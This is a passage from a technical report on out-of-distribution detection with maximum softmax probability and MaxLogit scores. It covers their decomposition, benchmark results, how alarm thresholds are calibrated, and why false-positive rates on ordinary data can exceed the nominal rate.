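For road scenes, they used networks that assign a class to every pixel, and computed both scores for each pixel. StreetHazards contains simulated streets with foreign objects inserted, and BDD-Anomaly contains real driving images in which motorcycles, bicycles and trains are the unknown classes. At a 5% miss rate, MaxLogit reduced the false-positive rate from 33.7% to 26.5% on StreetHazards, and from 24.5% to 14.0% on BDD-Anomaly.

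Many of the false positives lay along object boundaries. Where road meets pavement, the road logit falls as the pavement logit rises. Halfway across, the two are equal and the MSP dips to about 0.5, but the larger logit may change little. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest this may be why MaxLogit produced fewer false positives at boundaries, but they did not test the explanation separately.

Even with a false-positive rate of 14%, most flagged pixels would be false alarms, because unknown objects fill only 0.83% of a BDD-Anomaly image on average. If a detector caught 95% of the unknown pixels and flagged 14% of the ordinary ones, about one flagged pixel in 19 would belong to an unknown object. At MSP's 24.5% rate, about one in 32 would.

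### Direction and length of the activations

A logit depends on how well the activations match a class and on how large they are. Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separated these two influences. The final layer stores a weight vector $w_c$ for each class and multiplies it by the vector of activations, $h$. Leaving out the bias, the logit is

$$o_c = w_c \cdot h = \lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_c,$$

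where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the two vectors. In a trained network the weight vectors have nearly the same length for every class, so MaxLogit is roughly proportional to the largest cosine times the length of $h$, which is called the feature norm.

If the weight vectors have length 1, activations of length 10 with a cosine of 0.8 give a logit of 8, and so do activations of length 16 with a cosine of 0.5. MaxLogit cannot distinguish a close match with small activations from a loose match with large ones.

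Zhang and Xiang scored images by the cosine alone and by the norm alone, using a network trained on CIFAR-100, and averaged the AUROC over six OOD sets. They repeated this with focal loss, which gives more weight to hard examples, and with centre loss, which pulls the activations of each class together.

| Training loss | MSP | MaxLogit | Cosine alone | Norm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.2% | 81.0% | 81.8% | 56.9% |
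| Focal loss | 82.1% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 43.9% |
| Centre loss | 74.9% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 64.9% |

Nearly all of MaxLogit's detection performance came from the cosine. The norm was little better than guessing with cross-entropy and worse than guessing with focal loss, where it made MaxLogit worse than the cosine alone. MSP also outperformed MaxLogit with focal loss in the table, which contradicts Zhang and Xiang's general statement that MaxLogit outperforms MSP.

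They attribute the difference between MSP and MaxLogit mainly to the norm, much of which the softmax removes. Their cross-entropy results fit this poorly, because the cosine alone, which contains no norm, still beat MSP by more than five points. A more likely reason is that MSP depends only on the gaps between class logits, $\lVert h \rVert(\cos\theta_k - \cos\theta_c)$ for weight vectors of length 1, and so loses the size of the best cosine. The norm still affects MSP, because longer activations widen every gap, as a lower temperature would.

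The contribution of each part also depends on training. A cosine classifier uses only the angles during training, so the network can't reduce its loss by lengthening the activations. With cross-entropy, switching to a cosine classifier raised the AUROC of the norm alone from 56.9% to 76.4%, and of MaxLogit from 81.0% to 82.5%. With a cosine classifier and centre loss, the norm reached 89.9% and the cosine 77.4%, although the cosine usually scores higher.

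Zhang and Xiang suggest that training reduces an ordinary classifier's loss by lengthening the activations of easy images and neglecting hard ones. If so, a hard but ordinary photograph would have short activations and a low MaxLogit score, and could be wrongly flagged as out-of-distribution, a false positive. Unlike maximum softmax probability, MaxLogit does not lower an image's score when a rival class also has a high logit, but it can still flag ordinary images that match every class weakly.

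As a remedy, Zhang and Xiang add the cosine and the norm with adjustable weights instead of multiplying them. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the average AUROC was 81.8% for MSP, 86.6% for MaxLogit and 87.3% for the weighted sum. At a 5% false-positive rate, the three scores missed 68.8%, 61.2% and 54.7% of OOD images, respectively. On CIFAR-100, the weighted sum had a higher AUROC than MaxLogit but missed slightly more OOD images at the same false-positive rate (74.0% against 73.1%).

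### Recent comparisons

Shijo and colleagues tested both scores on six networks trained on ImageNet-1K and averaged the results over six OOD datasets. They do not say which class counts as positive in their FPR95, so it could be the share of OOD inputs accepted as in-distribution or the share of in-distribution inputs rejected as OOD. Lower is better either way.

| Network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MaxLogit | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, MaxLogit |
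|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 75.7% | 74.8% | 77.8% | 80.3% |
| MobileNetV3 | 77.6% | 83.2% | 75.0% | 66.4% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 81.9% | 79.1% | 56.8% | 55.9% |
| Vision Transformer | 85.9% | 83.2% | 45.2% | 39.9% |
| Swin Transformer | 83.7% | 83.6% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Eva | 88.0% | 87.6% | 40.9% | 36.6% |

MSP had the better AUROC on five of the six networks, but MaxLogit had the better FPR95 on five of the six. The rankings can differ because AUROC covers every threshold and FPR95 covers only one. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of score. Each score's AUROC was more than 12 points higher on Eva than on ResNet-50d, while the largest difference between the scores on any one network was 5.5 points.

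Even similar networks can give different rankings. MaxLogit led by almost five points on Zhang and Xiang's ResNet-50, but trailed by one on the ResNet-50d, a close relative trained on the same dataset. The training procedures and OOD sets differed, and the figures don't show which caused the reversal.

Shijo and colleagues propose adaptive top-k logits integration, which starts from the question of whether the lower logits help or hurt detection. They sorted each image's logits from largest to smallest and checked how well each position separated ordinary images from OOD ones. Some positions far down the list worked as well as the top logit, and others were nearly useless. Whether high values among the lower logits should count for or against an input also depended on the model. Counting them against it, as MSP does, worked better on ResNet-50d, while counting them in its favour, as the energy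 score does, worked better on MobileNetV3.

Their method therefore picks the positions and signs separately for each network, using artificial OOD examples made from the training data. It puts the chosen logits and the top logit on a common scale, then adds the average of the chosen logits, with their signs, to the top logit. Its average AUROC on this benchmark was 86.9%, against 82.1% for MSP and 81.9% for MaxLogit. ViM, an earlier method that combines logits with activations, reached 86.7%, also well above MSP and MaxLogit.

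Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many scores on smaller images, using a convolutional network trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. The in-distribution datasets were CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far by how closely the images resembled the in-distribution data, and used statistical tests to find the group of scores they could not distinguish from the best.

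MSP was in the leading group for detecting misclassified images on both networks. For OOD detection on the convolutional network, MaxLogit and energy were consistently among the leaders on near sets, but methods that use the geometry of the activations overtook them as the OOD images became less similar to the training images and the number of classes grew. On the vision transformer, most of the leading OOD detectors used gradients or reconstructed the activations. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that performance depends mainly on the structure of a network's learned activations, and less on how sophisticated the score is. They caution that their results may not apply to larger or newer networks.

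Their OOD tests also left out every in-distribution image that the classifier got wrong, so that flagging ordinary errors as OOD would not improve a score's results. This makes sense for comparing how well scores recognise new classes, but it leaves false positives on misclassified images out of the count.

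## How the alarm threshold is set

To get an alarm from MSP or MaxLogit, an engineer has to choose a threshold, usually by looking at how ordinary data score.

### Taking the threshold from held-out scores

The engineer first freezes the network, because further training or a new temperature would change its scores. The network then scores a calibration set, which consists of in-distribution inputs kept out of training and used only to set the threshold. The engineer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the value that leaves about 5% of them below it. In use, the detector flags every input that scores lower. For sorted scores $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$ and a nominal rate $\alpha$, the threshold is

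$$\tau = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \alpha n,$$

with $k$ rounded to a whole number.

With 1,000 held-out scores and a nominal rate of 5%, $k$ is 50, so the threshold is the 50th lowest score. Suppose the 49th lowest MSP score is 0.409 and the 50th is 0.412. With the threshold at 0.412, a new input with an MSP of 0.40 raises an alarm and one with 0.43 passes. Only 49 of the 1,000 held-out inputs, or 4.9%, score strictly below the threshold. That is close to the nominal 5%, but with 20 held-out scores the threshold would be the lowest score, and none of the 20 inputs would be flagged.

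This procedure needs no OOD data and depends only on the order of the scores. Repeating it corrects the MaxLogit threshold for any shift in the level of the logits. An engineer can also set MSP and MaxLogit to the same nominal rate, even though their scores are on different scales.

The procedure does not control the miss rate, because it uses no OOD inputs. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to the calibration inputs used to set the threshold. Whether new in-distribution inputs raise alarms at the same rate depends on the size and origin of the calibration set.

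### Fixed cut-offs

Hard-coding a round threshold such as 0.5 is simpler and needs no calibration set, but it does not control the false-positive rate. For a calibrated classifier, an MSP below 0.5 means only that the predicted label is more likely wrong than right.

An MSP cut-off of 0.5 would never raise an alarm on a two-class classifier, because the MSP can't fall below 0.5. On the MNIST network of Hein and colleagues, where ordinary digits had an average MSP of 0.991, it would flag fewer than 2% of digits. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared two ImageNet classifiers, a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, and on both the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images was an MSP of 0.38. A cut-off of 0.5 would flag the 5% of ordinary images below 0.38 plus all those between 0.38 and 0.5. For MaxLogit, a cut-off of 0.5 has no particular meaning.

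### Thresholds tuned on example anomalies

An engineer who has some OOD examples can choose the threshold that best separates them from ordinary data. This choice accounts for missed anomalies, but only those like the examples. Hendrycks and colleagues complained that most earlier researchers who did this tuned their detectors on a type of anomaly that they also used in the test.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured how much this overstates a detector's performance. They trained an image classifier on one dataset and chose the MSP threshold that best separated held-out images in that dataset from images in a second. They then tested the threshold on new images from the first dataset and on a third dataset that they had not used for tuning. They ran the same test on many other detectors, each on 308 combinations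 of three datasets, and compared the results with the usual two-dataset evaluation.

The detectors did much worse on anomalies they had not seen. A network trained directly to tell the first dataset from the second was almost perfect on those two, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when it was tested with the third, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors with more freedom to fit the examples lost the most accuracy. An MSP threshold is a single number, so it has little room to overfit, but it can still be set too high or too low.

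When an engineer sets the threshold using example anomalies, the false-positive rate also depends on which anomalies they collected. For example, four ordinary inputs might score 0.99, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.61. If the example anomalies score 0.90, 0.55 and 0.40, the threshold that best separates the two groups, weighted equally, is about 0.60, which flags no ordinary inputs. With the same classifier and ordinary inputs but anomalies that score 0.93, 0.92 and 0.90, the best threshold is just above 0.93, which flags two of the four ordinary inputs.

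*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a way to set the threshold without OOD examples. It uses a learned confidence score and picks the threshold that best separates correctly classified held-out inputs from misclassified ones. In all its tests, this threshold was higher than the best one for detecting OOD inputs. The paper calls the method conservative, which is fair in that a higher threshold misses fewer OOD inputs, but it also flags more in-distribution inputs by mistake.

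*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes a system that learns its threshold from anomalies that arrive during use. An expert examines every input that raises an alarm and a small random share of those that pass. The system uses the confirmed anomalies to calculate an upper limit on the miss rate for each possible threshold, then adopts the lowest threshold whose limit is acceptable, say 5%. At first it has no confirmed anomalies, so it sends every input to the expert.

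With high probability, the method keeps the miss rate below the limit once enough anomalies have arrived, provided the distributions don't change. (The "false positives" in the paper's title are what this report calls misses.) The method also keeps false positives as low as the limit on misses allows, though there may still be many.

### What benchmark tables leave untested

Researchers comparing detectors mostly avoid choosing a threshold. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) explains that any choice trades one kind of error against the other, so it reports AUROC and other metrics that need no fixed threshold. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, does much the same. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) lists MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-1K as 76.02% for OOD images similar to the training classes and 85.23% for dissimilar ones. AUROC measures only ranking,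 so neither number helps an engineer set a threshold.

FPR95 looks more practical than AUROC because it uses a threshold. The evaluation code picks that threshold, normally from the test scores themselves. *What Information Matters?* (2026) groups FPR95 with AUROC as independent of the threshold, which is true only in the sense that nobody has to pick one by hand. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) describes the typical set-up, in which researchers train on one part of the in-distribution data and compute every metric on the other part and an OOD dataset. This leaves no third part for setting a threshold beforehand.

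Suppose an engineer uses a calibration set to choose a threshold of 0.412 for a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, but 8% of the in-distribution test images score below it. The detector would then exceed its nominal rate by more than half. The benchmark instead sets its threshold from the in-distribution test scores. If 5% of them lie below 0.36, it reports the miss rate at 0.36, so the 8% never appears in the results.

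*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, uses the other reading of FPR95. Under that reading, the false-positive rate is actually measured, but at a threshold that nobody could set without already having the test anomalies.

Choosing the threshold on the test set is reasonable for comparing scores, since it puts every detector at the same operating point. To find out whether a threshold keeps its false-positive rate on new data, a researcher has to fix it on one set of ordinary inputs and count alarms on another. *AnomalyClaw* (2026), which presents a detector for visual anomalies, lists this transfer from calibration to test as something a detector can fail regardless of its AUROC, but leaves measuring it to future work. Shafaei and colleagues did apply their thresholds to fresh data, but they reported only overall accuracy. An accuracy of 70% could mean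 5% false positives and 55% misses, or the reverse.

### Misses at a 5% false-positive rate

A threshold can meet its target false-positive rate exactly and still miss most OOD inputs. Vishwakarma and colleagues illustrate thresholds with two bell curves of scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 4 for ordinary inputs and 0 for OOD inputs. A 5% false-positive rate puts the threshold at 2.36, and the detector misses only 0.9% of OOD inputs. If the OOD curve is centred on 2 instead, the same threshold still gives 5% false positives but misses 36% of OOD inputs. Cutting the misses to 5% would require a threshold of 3.64, which would flag 36% of ordinary inputs.

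Real scores can overlap far more. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 OOD images from ImageNet's validation set. ImageNet's creators had accepted each image as an example of a known class, but it shows something else, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. The table gives the share of these images that MSP and MaxLogit missed on eight networks, with the threshold at the 5th percentile of 48,365 in-distribution scores.

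| Network | Misses, MSP | Misses, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8% | 87.0% |
| SwinV2-B | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.0% | 73.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| DINOv2-g | 79.1% | 72.1% |
| EVA02-L | 70.5% | 67.8% |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | 71.6% |

MaxLogit missed fewer images than MSP on seven of the eight networks, but both missed more than two thirds on every network. More elaborate scores helped little. Across all 21 detectors tested, the best combination of network and detector still missed 64.4%. The 5% is again true by construction, because the threshold was set on the same 48,365 images that served as the in-distribution test data.

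These images are unusually hard. On NINCO, a set of 5,879 images from 64 unknown classes, Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 26 networks and found average miss rates of 47.2% to 78.8% for MSP and 37.8% to 81.2% for MaxLogit. Vishwakarma and colleagues cite earlier miss rates of 60% to 96% from the 2022 version of OpenOOD, again with thresholds that accept 95% of ordinary inputs.

### Known objects in OOD test sets

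Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in OOD test sets, so some recorded misses are images the detector was right to accept. Sometimes a whole class overlaps with a known one. For example, the Places dataset includes hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. In other cases the class is new but a known object happens to be in the picture, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky.

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 images in each test set and released those without known objects as cleaned sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues later ran EVA02-L on both the full and the cleaned sets. The miss rates below are for whichever of the 21 detectors did best on each set, at a 5% false-positive rate.

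| OOD test set | Images with a known object | Misses, full set | Misses, cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
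| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Cleaning lowered the miss rate on every set and cut the average from 22.6% to 12.2%. The exact values are uncertain because each cleaned set contains only 151 to 383 images. All the figures are also better than an engineer could expect, because they come from the best of 21 detectors, chosen on the test data.

If a fraction $c$ of a test set shows known objects, the recorded miss rate is

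$$m_{\text{recorded}} = (1 - c)\,m + c\,a,$$

where $m$ is the true miss rate and $a$ is the share of known-object images that pass. On Species, where $c$ is 0.57, the two miss rates in the table imply that $a$ is roughly 59%. That is well below the 95% of ordinary ImageNet images that pass, perhaps because many of the known objects are small or partly hidden. Even so, a detector that caught every real anomaly would be recorded as missing about a third of the set.

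Contaminated test images inflate the recorded miss rate more for better detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed these images from their Species sample, a vision transformer's recorded miss rate fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance, a stronger detector that measures how far an image's activations lie from those of the training classes.

The false-positive rate in these comparisons is 5% with or without the contaminating images, because the threshold comes from ImageNet images alone. The rate can change if researchers set the threshold using the OOD test set, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. To catch 95% of Textures, a detector must also flag most of the pictures of known objects in that set. This can raise the threshold, so contamination may account for part of the 56% false-positive rate they report for MaxLogit on Textures.

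## Why false positives exceed the nominal rate on ordinary data

An engineer who sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of ordinary scores expects about 5% of later ordinary inputs to raise an alarm. Five common problems can raise that rate or make alarms more frequent than the engineer expected. Setting the threshold on training data is a mistake. A limited calibration set, a detector that runs many times a minute, and a mixture of easy and hard inputs cause problems even when the engineer follows the procedure correctly. The new data may also differ slightly from the old, even though everyone treats them as the same. All five problems affect any detector that compares a score with a threshold, but MSP and MaxLogit make some of them worse.

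### A threshold set on training data

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss on the training images, which widens the gaps between the logits for each one. A new image from the same distribution had no influence on the weights, so it tends to score a little lower. If the threshold is the 5th percentile of the training scores, more than 5% of new ordinary images can fall below it.

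The quantile procedure assumes that scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. A new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) points out that a new image's score is not exchangeable with the training scores, because the network depends on the training images. New ordinary images therefore look more unusual than they are.

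In an invented example, the MaxLogit scores of training images follow a normal distribution with mean 12 and standard deviation 2, so the threshold for a nominal 5% false-positive rate is 8.71. If the scores of new ordinary images follow the same distribution shifted down by half a standard deviation, to a mean of 11, the false-positive rate is 12.6%, about two and a half times the nominal rate.

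Research on privacy gives some evidence that real networks are more confident on training data than on test data. A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular example was in the training data. According to the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), one such attack classifies an example as training data if its MSP is above a threshold, because training pushes the MSP of training examples towards 1. Another uses the softmax entropy, which is usually higher on test data.

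The gap can also be small. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021), in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that these attacks fail on overconfident networks, which score unseen images highly too. This would help a threshold set on training data, but the false-positive rate could still exceed the nominal rate, because it depends on the lowest few per cent of scores, whereas an attack's success depends on all of them. Suppose the threshold flags 5% of training images, and 90% of new images score exactly like training images. If the network misclassifies the other 10% and the threshold flags half of those, the false-positive rate is 4.5% + 5% = 9.5%.

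Haroush and colleagues checked their own detector, which combines evidence from every layer of a network. They converted each new image's score into a p-value, roughly the share of reference scores at least as extreme. If the reference is sound, the share of ordinary images with a p-value below any threshold should equal that threshold, so 5% fall below 0.05. With training images as the reference, most of the networks showed no excess of small p-values. The exception was a ResNet-34, whose excess appeared away from the extremes, so it would matter more at a nominal rate of 30% than at 1%. They repeated the check on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, using 800 held-out images per class as the reference and 200 others as the test, and the p-values were distributed as expected.

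So the size of the error varies between networks, and these experiments don't measure it for MSP or MaxLogit. It probably affects MSP more, because cross-entropy training directly raises the MSP of a correctly labelled training image but raises the top logit only as a side effect. The error would be far larger for some other detectors. For example, if a detector measures the distance to the nearest training image, every training image has a distance of zero, and a threshold set on those distances would flag almost every new image.

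A separate calibration set removes the problem, as long as it isn't also used to develop the network. Repeatedly changing the network to improve results on one held-out set gradually fits the network to that set as well. *CADet* (2022) raises this concern about the CIFAR-10 test images, which researchers had already used for years to compare designs.

### A calibration set of limited size

Even with untouched calibration data, the threshold depends on which inputs happen to be in the calibration set. A set with unusually many high scores gives a threshold that is too high, and the detector then exceeds its nominal false-positive rate for as long as that threshold is in use.

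The size of this effect doesn't depend on the score. Let $F(s)$ be the probability that a new ordinary input scores below $s$. If scores have a continuous distribution, then $F$ applied to a random ordinary score gives a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true false-positive rate of the threshold $s_{(k)}$ is $R = F(s_{(k)})$, so it behaves like the $k$-th lowest of $n$ independent random numbers between 0 and 1. This has a known distribution:

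$$R \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

For $n = 100$ and $k = 5$, the mean is 5/101, or 4.95%. Averaged over many calibration sets, the detector keeps its promise. The engineer has only one calibration set, though, and for that one the rate exceeds 5% whenever fewer than five of the 100 scores come from the lowest 5% of the distribution. The chance of this is a binomial sum:

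$$P(R > 0.05) = \sum_{j=0}^{4} \binom{100}{j}\, 0.05^{\,j}\, 0.95^{\,100-j} \approx 0.436.$$

About 44% of calibration sets therefore give a detector whose true false-positive rate is above the nominal rate. The excess is usually modest, but about 9% of all sets give a rate above 8%, and 2.4% give a rate above 10%. The same calculation for other calibration set sizes follows.

| Calibration scores | Threshold | Mean true rate | Chance that it exceeds 5% | Rate exceeded by 1 set in 20 |
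|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Lowest | 4.76% | 36% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 5th lowest | 4.95% | 44% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 50th lowest | 5.00% | 48% | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 500th lowest | 5.00% | 49% | 5.4% |

Using more data to set the threshold makes the excess smaller but no less frequent. With 10,000 scores, the rate still exceeds 5% almost half the time, though by an amount few users would notice. An engineer who wants the rate to be below 5% with high probability has to set the threshold below the 5th percentile.

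Novello and colleagues tested the Beta distribution on SVHN, which comes with about 530,000 extra images. They divided these into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold for a nominal rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate on all the remaining images. The 53 rates varied around 10% and closely followed the Beta distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points in this case.

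The false-positive rate that a paper guarantees is often an average over calibration sets. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) criticises this guarantee as weak because it doesn't limit the rate for the particular calibration set an engineer has. Haroush and colleagues, who offer such a guarantee, reply in effect that their detector's false-positive rate stayed within the guaranteed limit in practice.

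The formula also assumes that the calibration scores are independent. A thousand consecutive video frames can contain much less information than a thousand separate photographs. If the frames consist of 100 groups of ten nearly identical frames, the row for 100 scores describes the uncertainty better than the row for 1,000, and one calibration set in 20 would give a false-positive rate above 8.9%.

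Measuring the false-positive rate introduces further chance variation. With 200 independent test inputs and a true rate of 5%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so a result of 7% would not be unusual. If the threshold comes from only 100 calibration scores, the combined standard deviation is about 2.6 points. A measured rate of 8% instead of 5% in a small experiment could therefore be due to chance alone.

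### Many inputs an hour

A nominal rate applies to one input, but a detector on a moving machine may check every camera frame. If each ordinary input raises an alarm with probability $p$, and the inputs are independent, then the chance of at least one false alarm among $m$ inputs is

$$1 - (1-p)^m.$$

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance of flagging at least one of ten independent in-distribution inputs is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. If an unlucky calibration set results in a true rate of 8%, the chance is 57%.

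The average number of false alarms is $mp$. At ten readings a second, there are 36,000 readings an hour, so a rate of 0.1% gives an average of 36 false alarms an hour, and a rate of 5% gives 1,800. To average one an hour, the engineer needs a rate of 0.0028%. Achieving this rate requires about 36,000 calibration scores, even if the lowest one is used as the threshold.

Successive frames look alike, so they are not independent. This changes the 40% chance of at least one alarm in ten frames, but not the average of 36 flagged readings an hour. If all ten frames are identical, either all of them raise an alarm or none does, so the chance of at least one alarm is 5%. The average number of alarms is still 0.5, because 5% of the runs produce ten alarms each. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on each other, so the hourly figure holds for any amount of correlation.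 Correlation does change how the flagged readings are grouped. If every false alarm lasts two seconds, or 20 readings, the 36 flagged readings form fewer than two separate interruptions an hour.

Experiments with car warning systems show that the false-positive rate can depend heavily on whether false alarms are counted per short interval or per longer window. These systems don't use MSP or MaxLogit, but they also compare scores with thresholds repeatedly. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tested alarms meant to predict when a driver would take back control from an automated system. With a target of 5% per short interval, 5.3% of the intervals without a takeover had a false alarm, but 10.0% of the longer windows made up of such intervals contained one. Two independent intervals would give about the same rate, so the alarms within a window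 must have been strongly correlated or the windows very short. When the threshold was instead based on the highest risk score in each window, a 2% target produced false alarms in 2.3% of windows.

For MSP or MaxLogit, the threshold can be set from the lowest score in each calibration run. The nominal rate then applies to whole runs, so correlation within a run no longer matters. The calibration set is smaller, however, because each run contributes only one score.

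Ignoring alarms that last only a moment also reduces the number of false positives. *LSRE* (2025) tests a detector of dangerous traffic situations on 30 minutes of uneventful simulated driving. The detector flagged 8.29% of the frames, and adding a filter that factors in earlier frames before changing the alarm state reduced this to 0.98%. Such a filter helps much less with false alarms that persist because the scene is difficult, and it can delay correct alarms.

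*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts a run of consecutive alarms as one event and compares its monitors at 0.5, 1 and 2 false events per minute. Those rates are far too high for a car on the road, but the paper notes that its 50 minutes of validation driving are too short to measure a rate like one per hour.

Small counts cause the same difficulty in *Gating Before Commitment* (2026), which tested a system for anticipating conflicts between an automated car and other road users. In 5.86 minutes of ordinary city driving, the original version raised nine triggers and an improved version raised two false triggers, or about 20 an hour. If triggers occur independently, a count of two is compatible with any rate from about 2.5 to 74 an hour. On eight minutes of motorway driving from another dataset, the original version raised 203 triggers.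 The difference could have several causes, including that the motorway recordings had ten readings a second instead of two and that the system was not designed on such data.

The threshold controls the false-positive rate per reading, so a detector that takes many readings an hour may raise many false alarms even when it is working as intended. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) avoids this problem by keeping a running total of evidence, designed so that the chance of it ever causing a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs.

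### Easy and hard inputs

A false-positive rate of 5% is an average over all ordinary inputs, and few inputs may be close to it. If 90% of them are easy and raise an alarm 1% of the time, while the other 10% are hard and raise one 41% of the time, the overall rate is

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 41\% = 5\%.$$

Even with a correct threshold and an arbitrarily large calibration set, a detector that receives only hard inputs for a while will have a false-positive rate more than eight times the nominal rate. Over ten hard inputs, it has a 99.5% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 9.6% over ten easy inputs (assuming the inputs within each run are otherwise independent). Hard inputs often come in runs because a camera that faces a cluttered or badly lit scene will face it for some time.

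The overall false-positive rate also changes with the mixture. If the hard share grows from 10% to 30%, the rate rises to 13%, even though the rate within each group stays the same.

Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) measured such differences for MaxLogit in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They set one threshold for a 5% false-positive rate and calculated the rate separately for each class. Their datasets included GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign images. They report the share of images accepted, and the table shows the false-positive rates calculated from those shares.

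| In-distribution data | Network | Classes | Lowest rate in any class | Highest rate in any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 10 | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 10 | 1.7% | 11.1% |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 10 | 3.3% | 9.0% |
| GTSRB | AlexNet | 43 | 0% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 100 | 0% | 16.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 100 | 0% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet | 1,000 | 0% | 27.1% |

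Some of this spread is chance, especially in the last rows. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class. Even if every class had a true rate of 5%, the worst of the 1,000 classes would show a rate of about 18%. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across classes. Guarrera and colleagues found 1.9 points on the WideResNet, so most of the difference between the CIFAR-10 classes is real.

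In simulations that made some CIFAR-10 classes more common and others rarer, the overall false-positive rate moved further from 5% as the class proportions moved further from their original values, but typically only by about one percentage point. A change in class proportions is therefore a minor concern for a detector with ten similar classes, but it matters more when a rare class has a very high false-positive rate.

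MaxLogit worsens this problem because the top logit has a different usual range for each predicted class. *Standardized Max Logits* (2021) found this in networks that label road scenes pixel by pixel. With a single threshold, the detector can miss an unknown object that resembles a class with high logits, and it flags ordinary pixels of a class with low logits. MSP has the same weakness when some classes closely resemble others. *A Simple Adjustment Improves Out-of-Distribution Detection for Any Classifier* (Tkachenko, Mueller and Northcutt) gives the example of ImageNet networks, which are typically very confident about bananas but not about the ten similar kinds of lizard.

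For MSP, hard inputs also include misclassified ones, which Hendrycks and Gimpel meant the score to detect. *Consensus Synergizes with Memory* (2021) argues more broadly that neither MSP nor MaxLogit can distinguish hard ordinary inputs from anomalies, and that standardising the maximum logits by class doesn't solve this.

Other detectors can have even larger differences between classes. Guarrera and colleagues also tested two detectors that learn from all the logits, with the same overall target of 5%. On the traffic signs, the one based on nearest neighbours had a false-positive rate of 67.5% in its own worst class. The other, a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the ordinary data, had a rate of 99.2% in its own worst class. Checking only the average rate would not have revealed either problem.

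The obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each predicted class. Guarrera and colleagues report that this brought the MaxLogit false-positive rates of all ten CIFAR-10 classes to almost exactly 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points. Chance alone would make the rates vary far more on new images, so they apparently set and checked the thresholds on the same images, and the result is weak evidence of how the thresholds would perform in later use. Separate thresholds also need more data. Dividing 1,000 calibration scores among ten classes leaves 100 for each, and one class in 20 can then be expected to have a false-positive rate above 8.9%. On ImageNet, separate thresholds also raised the average miss rate from 57% to 65% for MaxLogit and from 64% to 70% for MSP.

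Setting a separate threshold for each class doesn't help if the hard inputs are, for example, the dark photographs in every class. Inputs can be grouped in ways other than by class, and no procedure can equalise the false-positive rate across groups that nobody has thought of.

### New data that are not quite the same

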